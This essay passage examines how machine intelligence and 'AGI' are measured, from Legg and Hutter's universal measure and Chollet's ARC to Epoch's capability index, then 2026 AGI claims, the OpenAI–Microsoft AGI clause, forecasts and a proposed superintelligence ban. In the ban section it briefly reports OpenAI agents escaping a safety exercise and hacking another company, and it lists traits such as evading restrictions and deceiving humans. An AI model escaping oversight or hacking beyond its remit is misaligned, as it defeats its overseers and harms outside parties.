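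Legg and Hutter knew about this and expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large it can be. For any program, even one that does nothing, they construct a reference machine that gives most of the weight to one environment. This environment gives normal rewards as long as the agent behaves exactly like the chosen program, and none after it deviates. On that machine, the chosen program gets close to the highest possible score. They also show that AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the top score on its own reference machine, can score close to zero on another.

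These machines are contrived, and nobody would choose one in good faith. But Leike and Hutter also report that the search for a natural reference machine has so far failed, so somebody has to pick one. The measure is still "in no way anthropocentric", as Legg and Hutter describe it, because a preference for one programming language is not a preference for humans. However, the choice of language can determine which agent scores highest.

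### The anytime test

Legg and Hutter defined intelligence but left others to develop a test for it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls their definition unsuitable for directly evaluating real agents and develops an approximate version.

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had already designed something closer to an exam in *Measuring Universal Intelligence: Towards an Anytime Intelligence Test* (2010). They replaced *K* with a computable measure that also takes a program's running time into account. The test starts with a very simple environment, then moves to a more complex one if the examinee does well or a simpler one if it does badly, so it should suit an animal, a person or a future machine. Good and bad outcomes balance, so an agent acting at random averages zero. The examiner can stop at any time and still have a score, which becomes more accurate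 the longer the test runs.

In 2011 a team that included both of them gave a simplified version to people and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns which actions pay off in which situations. People and the algorithm scored about the same, although hardly anyone would say that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. People's advantages probably lie in environments much richer than small artificial ones, where they can use what they know about objects, language and other people. A test that excludes such knowledge is fair to every kind of agent, but it may no longer measure much of what we wanted to know about.

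### Chollet's case for a human scope

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a human frame of reference is both legitimate and necessary. He begins by objecting to tests of skill. We can safely infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used a general ability to learn it. But a program may play equally well because its developers built in the strategy or trained it on millions of games. With enough built-in knowledge or data, Chollet says, developers can give a program as much skill as they like. No single skill therefore demonstrates intelligence in a machine, except the skill of learning new things.

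He concludes that a test should measure how efficiently a system acquires skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

The difficulty of generalising is greater when the final task differs more from what the system practised. Suppose two systems begin with the same prior knowledge, worth 100 units, and learn a game to the same standard. One needs 100 units of practice and the other 10,000. The first divides by 200 and the second by 10,100, so the first is about 50 times as efficient. A program with a built-in strategy needs no practice, but its prior knowledge goes into the denominator and keeps its score down. (Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly either.)

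No learner is efficient at everything, because the assumptions that help it with some problems hurt it with others. People, for example, are good at finding a short route that visits every city on a map. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a very simple rule that always goes to the farthest unvisited city, even though the two problems are almost identical for a computer. A measure of intelligence therefore means little until somebody states which tasks it averages over.

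Chollet chooses to measure intelligence across the range of tasks that people can learn, because he thinks it is the only range we can assess. We have no experience of a general intelligence built for some other range, and might not recognise one. So he designed the first ARC puzzles to assume only knowledge close to what he believes people are born with, which gives people and machines roughly the same starting point. This includes knowing that objects persist and that small quantities can be counted.

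### Human tasks, human scores, or both?

The argument is a better case for testing machines on human tasks than for scoring them against people, and even the case for human tasks is slightly overstated. People can assess many things they can't do. A biologist who could never work out a protein's shape in her head can check a program's prediction in the laboratory, and anyone can see which of two chess programs wins. But people can't decide which of the infinitely many checkable tasks belong in the test without consulting human interests.

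Legg and Hutter now seem to accept at least the option of limiting their score to tasks of human interest. Both co-wrote the Google DeepMind paper on superintelligence by Genewein and colleagues, who describe their use of the score as "not literal". They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of "current and future human interest". People would then choose the tasks, but the rest of the formula would stay the same.

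Chollet's formula contains no human scores, so an examiner could use it to compare two machines without ever testing a person. ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, divides the median human number of moves by the machine's. On any single level, however, a different human baseline would leave the ranking of two machines unchanged, apart from the limit on bonuses. The baseline matters only when scores from many levels are averaged, because it affects how much each level contributes. The designers could have used the shortest possible solution instead, but they would have lost a check that someone who has never seen the games can solve them, and a score that means something to a reader.

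Prior knowledge is harder to measure. Chollet's formula for intelligence divides by it, but nobody knows how to quantify the knowledge a language model can apply to a puzzle after training on much of the internet. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem by counting only moves within the game. Its scores therefore measure how efficiently a model learns given everything it already knows, which is narrower than what the formula defines.

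### Fast learners instead of general ones

In February 2026 Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv proposed giving up generality as a goal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* instead proposes a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do and can also fill gaps in human ability. It therefore measures progress by how fast a system learns.

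The paper requires a definition of AI's goal to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and finds that earlier ones fail. It rejects Legg and Hutter's as infeasible, because a system with finite energy can't do well in infinitely many environments. That is a valid objection to using their definition as a goal, but a scale can still rank agents correctly even if none of them will ever reach the top. The paper also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method is best for every problem. But the theorem gives all problems equal weight, while Legg and Hutter give simple environments far more weight, so some agents do score higher than others.

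The paper criticizes Chollet for calling human intelligence "general" while admitting that it is general only in a limited sense. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have defended the word, arguing that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. The paper counters that people never have enough of any of these, and in practice handle a tiny fraction of possible problems. This seems right, but it is mostly a reason to use the word "general" more carefully, and Chollet had already limited his measure to a stated scope.

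The two proposals disagree more seriously about prior knowledge. Suppose one model has read every accounting manual in print and masters a new bookkeeping program in an hour, while another starts with very little knowledge and takes a day. The first model wins easily on speed, but the second might win on Chollet's formula because it learned more relative to what it already knew. Goldfeder and colleagues would be happy with the first model, since they recommend training systems on large amounts of unlabelled data to give them generic knowledge to draw on. An employer should probably agree with them, but a scientist who wants to know how well the model learns should side with Chollet.

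Superhuman adaptable intelligence also depends on a human yardstick, because human performance sets the level to exceed and people decide which tasks are important. The paper does drop the idea that people are the *limit* of what AI should do, which is easier to defend than dropping the yardstick itself.

### Rating the questions

Another way to avoid using human scores is to measure the difficulty of each question directly. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* because average scores don't predict results on individual questions. For example, DeepSeek-R1 got 79.8% on the AIME mathematics contest, but that figure doesn't help anyone predict whether it will solve a particular problem, even one they know is very easy.

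Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or understanding other minds. Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", with a description and three example questions for every level. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might be level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for arithmetic. The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale.

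To measure a model's ability on one scale, researchers take the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other, plot how often the model succeeds at each level of demand, and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. METR fits the same kind of curve for its time horizons, but uses the time humans take to do a task instead of its demand rating.

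This number is more stable than an average. Llama answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of each of the hardest ones would lower its average to below 40%, but its success rate at each level would not change, so its ability would still be 4.3. Unlike the results of factor analysis, the number also doesn't depend on which other models took the test. Zhou and colleagues note that the factors researchers found in language models changed within months as new models joined the sample.

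The scales can also explain why a model fails. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to predict success on individual questions from unfamiliar benchmarks, and their predictions were better than those of methods that used the text of the questions. This is good evidence that the scales, though written by people, capture something real about the models.

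The calculation uses no human test scores, but almost every other part of the method depends on people. The list of abilities draws on human psychology as well as research on animals and AI. Most of the questions come from benchmarks that people wrote for their own purposes, and very few test spatial reasoning or social understanding. Five people rated a sample to check GPT-4o's ratings, which agreed closely with theirs (correlations between 0.75 and 0.94). One scale, "volume", is explicitly a human measurement, since it follows the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need.

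These scales have no upper limit, so in principle they avoid the ceiling on percentiles. But somebody still has to write the level 7 questions and recognise them as level 7. If neither people nor the rating model can follow a problem, the problem's rating will be a guess.

### One scale from many benchmarks

Epoch AI's index of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, doesn't use ratings. It estimates the difficulty of benchmarks and the capability of models together, from the scores alone. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in December 2025. For a model that scores a fraction *s* on a benchmark, the formula is:

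log[*s* / (1 − *s*)] = *a* × (*C* − *D*)

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores.

This links models that took different sets of benchmarks. For example, let *a* be 1 throughout, and suppose model X scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. The left side of the formula is then about 1 for the easy benchmark and −1 for the hard one, so the hard one is 2 units more difficult. Model Y took only the hard benchmark and scored 73%, so it is 2 units more capable than X. The formula predicts that Y would score about 95% on the easy benchmark. As models approach full marks on old benchmarks, Epoch can add harder ones to the same scale, as long as some models have taken both the old and the new.

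*The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. A week later Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch set the units by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Fable 5.2 is therefore further ahead of GPT-5 than GPT-5 was of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it makes no sense to call it 16% more capable than GPT-5.

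No point on the scale marks human level. Epoch could try to add one by entering a person's benchmark scores as if they came from another model, but the fit would probably be poor. The formula assumes that whoever does well on a hard benchmark will do even better on an easy one, and "hard" means hard for AI models. A typical adult might solve most visual puzzles that 2024 models failed, yet miss almost every question on a doctoral physics exam that those models could handle. A single value of *C* can't describe both results.

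The same assumption hides unevenness among models. Two models can tie at 174 with quite different strengths, and neither of the top two in November met Epoch's standard for an employee. The ranking also depends on which benchmarks people choose, and they tend to test most what they can easily mark. If the collection contained fewer mathematics and coding benchmarks and more that tested tact or drawing, the same models might well rank differently.

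### An imitation game without people

The Turing test can also be run without humans. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (May 2026), Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues extended it to any two agents that can exchange messages. Agent B questions an unknown partner, which is either another copy of B or a different agent, A, instructed to imitate B. A passes against B if B can't identify its partner more reliably than by guessing. The researchers reason that an agent that can convincingly imitate another must be able to do what the other does.

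Nine language models played 2,160 games with one another, and each model's score was the average of its success as an imitator and as a judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 0.77, and the small model Ministral 8B came last with 0.45. The order matched a leading benchmark-based ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, except that two pairs of neighbours swapped places. The match is striking for a test with no questions, answer key or human judge, although nine models of very different sizes are fairly easy to rank.

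Individual passes mean less than the overall ranking. GPT-5.4 caught Gemini in 95% of the games in which Gemini imitated it, but recognised a real copy of itself in only 18%. Imitators and real copies are equally likely, so its overall accuracy was about 56%, not far above guessing. Gemini therefore came close to passing, even though GPT-5.4 almost always rejected it. GPT-5.4 imitated Claude Opus 4.6 much more convincingly. Opus recognised its real copies 39 times out of 40 but did not catch GPT-5.4 once in 40 games.

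The comparisons don't always form a consistent order. Under the strictest standard, when A passed against B and B passed against C, A also passed against C in just under 60% of cases.

French's objection to the old game, that an able machine can fail for reasons unrelated to ability, also applies to the new one. In an extreme example from Mitropolsky and colleagues, every copy of B has a secret password and B begins by asking for it, so no outsider can pass, however intelligent. They propose letting the imitator question a copy of B beforehand, which defeats this trick. In practice, the extra preparation greatly improved Gemini's imitation of Opus but made some other imitations worse, apparently because the imitator exaggerated what it had seen.

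Judges also relied heavily on style and identity, as people do. Of the games that included a recognisable type of probe, 88.5% had questions about things like formatting or which model the partner was, and only 7.2% relied purely on substantive questions about subjects like mathematics, science or coding. When the researchers told Opus to ignore style and identity, it caught only 4% of Gemini's imitations, down from 55%, but it still caught Ministral in 24 games out of 25. Substantive questions were enough to expose a much weaker model, but the judge had mostly relied on writing style to tell two strong models apart.

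## What happens when announcements, contracts and forecasts rest on "human-level"?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He did not give a definition. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the same briefing. The following Monday, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major OpenAI partner, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

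R&D World reports that Huang had earlier told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. He meant an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero.

OpenAI's other leaders gave different answers. About a week before the launch, Sam Altman said the company was not quite at AGI but by the end of the year would have an internal system he would call AGI. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company was 80% of the way there, according to Huxiu. Altman has also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", as reported in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

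### Astra and the proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which has its own research conference and journal, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, test or threshold, and that researchers have never agreed on a test for AGI.

Astra came closest to a clear pass on ARC-AGI-3, the games without instructions. It scored nearly the maximum when ARC Prize's harness let it use OpenAI's features for keeping track of earlier work. It also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Its results were less decisive on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line (57.9%), and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions (57.2%, even with tools).

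The AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for two of the older tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Evidence from an earlier model is a weak substitute, since GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test convincingly only with a persona prompt. Another proposal is the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Astra cannot take that test without a body.

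OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof within days of the AGI claims. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. The AGI Society therefore warns against crediting Astra with the combined abilities of OpenAI's systems.

ARC Prize was more cautious about Astra's score than Brockman was. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said a top score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and in September it said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and a definite way to win, so they test only part of that ability.

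One proposal does have a pass mark. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies' claims, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited the list in his reply to Huang. Three of the tasks require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, so a system has to manage at least one of these to pass. Because hardly any human could do that, the list is a strange test of human-level intelligence, though a reasonable one for an extraordinary machine.

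### Did AGI arrive years ago?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks Brockman's announcement came several years late. He separates how general a system is from how good it is, and counts even the first large language models as general, though they were barely articulate. Developers trained them only to predict the next word, but predicting words well requires knowing a lot about the world. He suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning a system that masters it gains much broader abilities.

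Musser objects that this isn't true of people. Someone with brain damage can lose language and still do math, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language and reasoning so cleanly, and that they can also use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet. He expects it to be more compact than a person and to have read far less, yet to learn and reason much better. That is a sensible goal for research, but no human meets it, so a machine could fall short of it and still be at human level.

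Goertzel has used Astra and says that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. His first point is almost a concession, because a machine that could do everything he does would be well above the human average. However, he presumably gives it only the parts of his work that suit it.

The complaint about reliability seems stronger, because it applies to any definition that involves doing a job. Huxiu describes a small AI-run shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent, approved leave requests indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. Astra was a week old at the time, so the shop is evidence about earlier models. Marcus argues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to a *Nature* essay that had declared AGI already here, that benchmark scores are not the same as flexibility in the real world. Toby Walsh of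 the University of New South Wales promised to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

Walsh and Agüera y Arcas could both be right. A system may meet Agüera y Arcas's standard for generality and still fail at something a child finds easy, because that standard does not require it to match people at everything.

### The clause in the Microsoft contract

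The choice of definition has no consequences for most of these people, but it once did for OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI's charter ties AGI to "most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that economic value depends on wages, regulation and whatever a society chooses to reward. A mission statement can be that vague, but OpenAI's deal with Microsoft also came to depend on the term AGI.

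When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to it. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*, OpenAI explained in 2023 that its nonprofit board would decide when the company had "attained AGI", and that Microsoft's licenses would not cover such a system. The idea was that AGI would matter too much to belong to one company, but the arrangement also meant that OpenAI would get its technology back if its own board decided AGI had arrived.

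*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from there. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would have AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

An accountant could check whether this threshold had been met, but it measures earnings rather than intelligence. A company might earn $100 billion from a narrow program that placed advertisements very well, while a machine that could do every job in the economy might earn far less if five competitors sold equally good machines at cost.

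OpenAI (2025) announced new terms in October 2025, and new terms followed six months later.

| Terms | Who decides that AGI has arrived | What depends on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, as OpenAI described them | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licenses exclude AGI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | Revenue sharing ends, as do Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to confidential research methods |
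| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing; payments and licenses have fixed terms |

The 2025 terms had already reduced what was at stake in the panel's decision. Whatever it decided, Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, and would lose access to the research methods in 2030 at the latest. The panel would still have had to decide in private whether AGI had been reached, a question on which researchers had failed to agree, and a revenue-sharing agreement depended on the answer. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition had not changed.

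Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the trigger. Both companies published the same terms on April 27 (OpenAI, 2026; Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft has a nonexclusive license through 2032, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. These payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause. His reading seems right. The new principles Altman published that month also put less weight on AGI than the charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

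When a reporter asked Brockman in September whether he was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the word no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept. Under the 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel. Huxiu declines to infer a motive from the order of events, and companies have many reasons to simplify a contract. But the contract change makes Brockman's remark weaker evidence, because OpenAI could now announce an AGI era without anyone having to check.

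### What exactly are forecasters predicting?

Forecasts of AGI also depend on which definition the forecaster had in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, compares two questions from the same survey of AI researchers. The survey's results appeared in a journal in October 2025, but respondents answered it in 2023.

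| Milestone | Median date in the 2022 survey | Median date in the 2023 survey |
|---|---:|---:|
| High-level machine intelligence: machines outperform people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | 2164 | 2116 |

The two medians from 2023 are 69 years apart. One question asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other asked the same about every *occupation*. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second milestone should arrive no later than the first. The survey said to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions, so the gap shouldn't reflect the economic deployment that Sarma and colleagues say full automation also requires. The researchers who answered probably imagined different things, perhaps a list of separate exercises for "task" and a surgeon's whole working life for "occupation".

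Combining dates for different milestones isn't sensible. The average of 2047 and 2116, about 2081, isn't a forecast of either milestone. Even with one definition, framing the question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

Forecasting sites deal with this by specifying in advance what would settle the question. Metaculus has separate questions for "weak" and "strong" AGI, and some of its criteria include robotics. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates based on such criteria have gone from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025. These estimates differ from the survey's 2116 partly because the two groups were forecasting different events and partly because the researchers answered before most of today's models existed.

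A change over time in the answers to one question is more informative than a gap between the answers to two questions. Estimates moved earlier under every definition that Sarma and colleagues examined, so the shift can't come only from people adopting an easier definition. A shared definition wouldn't end the argument either. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

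Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners watch for specific events instead of a date for AGI. One such event would be an AI system completing a several-week software project on its own, and another would be AI systems automating more than half of AI research. A government could act on either event without deciding whether to call the AI human-level.

### Banning superintelligence

Lawmakers have tried both approaches in a single bill. On the day of Brockman's remark, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence, with Representative Greg Casar as cosponsor. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) links the proposal to an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked another company.

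Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A second definition covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most researchers would call a system that only matches people AGI, not superintelligence. If Brockman was right about Astra, OpenAI had released a system that the sponsors wanted to outlaw that same day.

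The bill released on September 23 no longer seems to include the word "match". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes a ban on systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. The same week, President Trump told the United Nations that he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

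A regulator would struggle to apply the main definition even without the word "match", because it doesn't say which humans to compare the system with, and "a broad range" of tasks is no more precise than the "most" tasks in DeepMind's levels. This vagueness is more serious because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison in some cases. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, points out that they cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Developers would need to know whether a model would be illegal before they trained it.

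The bill also bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

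These traits don't require a comparison with people, and evaluators can already test for some of them. OpenAI itself rated Astra as "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. A regulator could probably already use the hacking trait as a criterion.

The list is too broad. Reason notes that the sponsors' own press release said today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, which would make those models illegal. The deception criterion is even easier to meet. GPT-4.5 persuaded most of its judges that it was human, and even Eliza persuaded nearly a quarter. A regulator would have to ban Eliza too unless it interpreted "deceive" as requiring a minimum level of skill.

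Reason treats this breadth as a flaw, but the sponsors may not mind that the bill covers today's leading models, because it would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hoped for medical breakthroughs. The list of traits doesn't make clear which systems would be left to produce them.

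The bill has not become law. In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, AI that designs and builds better AI. That is a narrower target, but Reason says the term appears only once in the original bill, without a definition. A new bill would need to specify how much of the work the AI has to do to count, since AI companies already use their models for research.

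### An empty term or a blurred border?

One explanation for this trouble is that "AGI" has no meaning, as Altman's phrase "irrelevant marketing term" suggests, and Johnson argues that nobody can judge whether Astra is AGI without a stable definition. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different explanation in June 2026. He argued that the borders of any region look vaguer as one gets near them, so we should expect confusion about whether we have reached AGI if we are close.

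Irving's comparison explains why people agree about the clear cases, which the first explanation doesn't. Nobody calls a pocket calculator AGI, and hardly anybody would deny the term to a machine that could learn and do every job as well as the people who now do it. An empty term would have no clear cases. "Adult" also has a meaning, even though its boundary is blurred and a 17-year-old may be more mature than a 19-year-old.

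If the border is blurred, as in the comparison, people should disagree most just as machines cross it. This also counters Huxiu's argument that so much disagreement proves AGI has not arrived, because a real arrival would end it. But the disagreement doesn't show that machines are crossing the border now, since a term with no agreed meaning would cause it too.

But vagueness about where AGI begins explains only part of the disagreement in September. The term also has different meanings. Agüera y Arcas was talking about breadth, OpenAI's charter defines AGI by paid work, ARC Prize focuses on efficient learning, and Huang once had a billion-dollar app in mind. People have long defined AGI in different ways, but this made little practical difference while no machine met any of the definitions.

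The word "London" has the same problem. Someone setting out from Edinburgh doesn't need to know exactly where London begins, but someone in Watford might. The town is inside the M25, the motorway that circles the capital, but outside Greater London. Whether Watford is in London depends on which boundary you mean, so a closer look at the town won't settle the question.

That works for researchers, who can say which definition they are using and accept some doubt near its edge. Contracts and criminal laws also need a sharp line. The law draws one for adulthood by choosing a birthday, which is arbitrary but easy to check. The closest equivalent for AI may be a limit on the computing power used to train a model. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Microsoft included such a limit for models that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI. Regulators could check computing power from a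 company's records, but they would have to keep revising the limit because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less.
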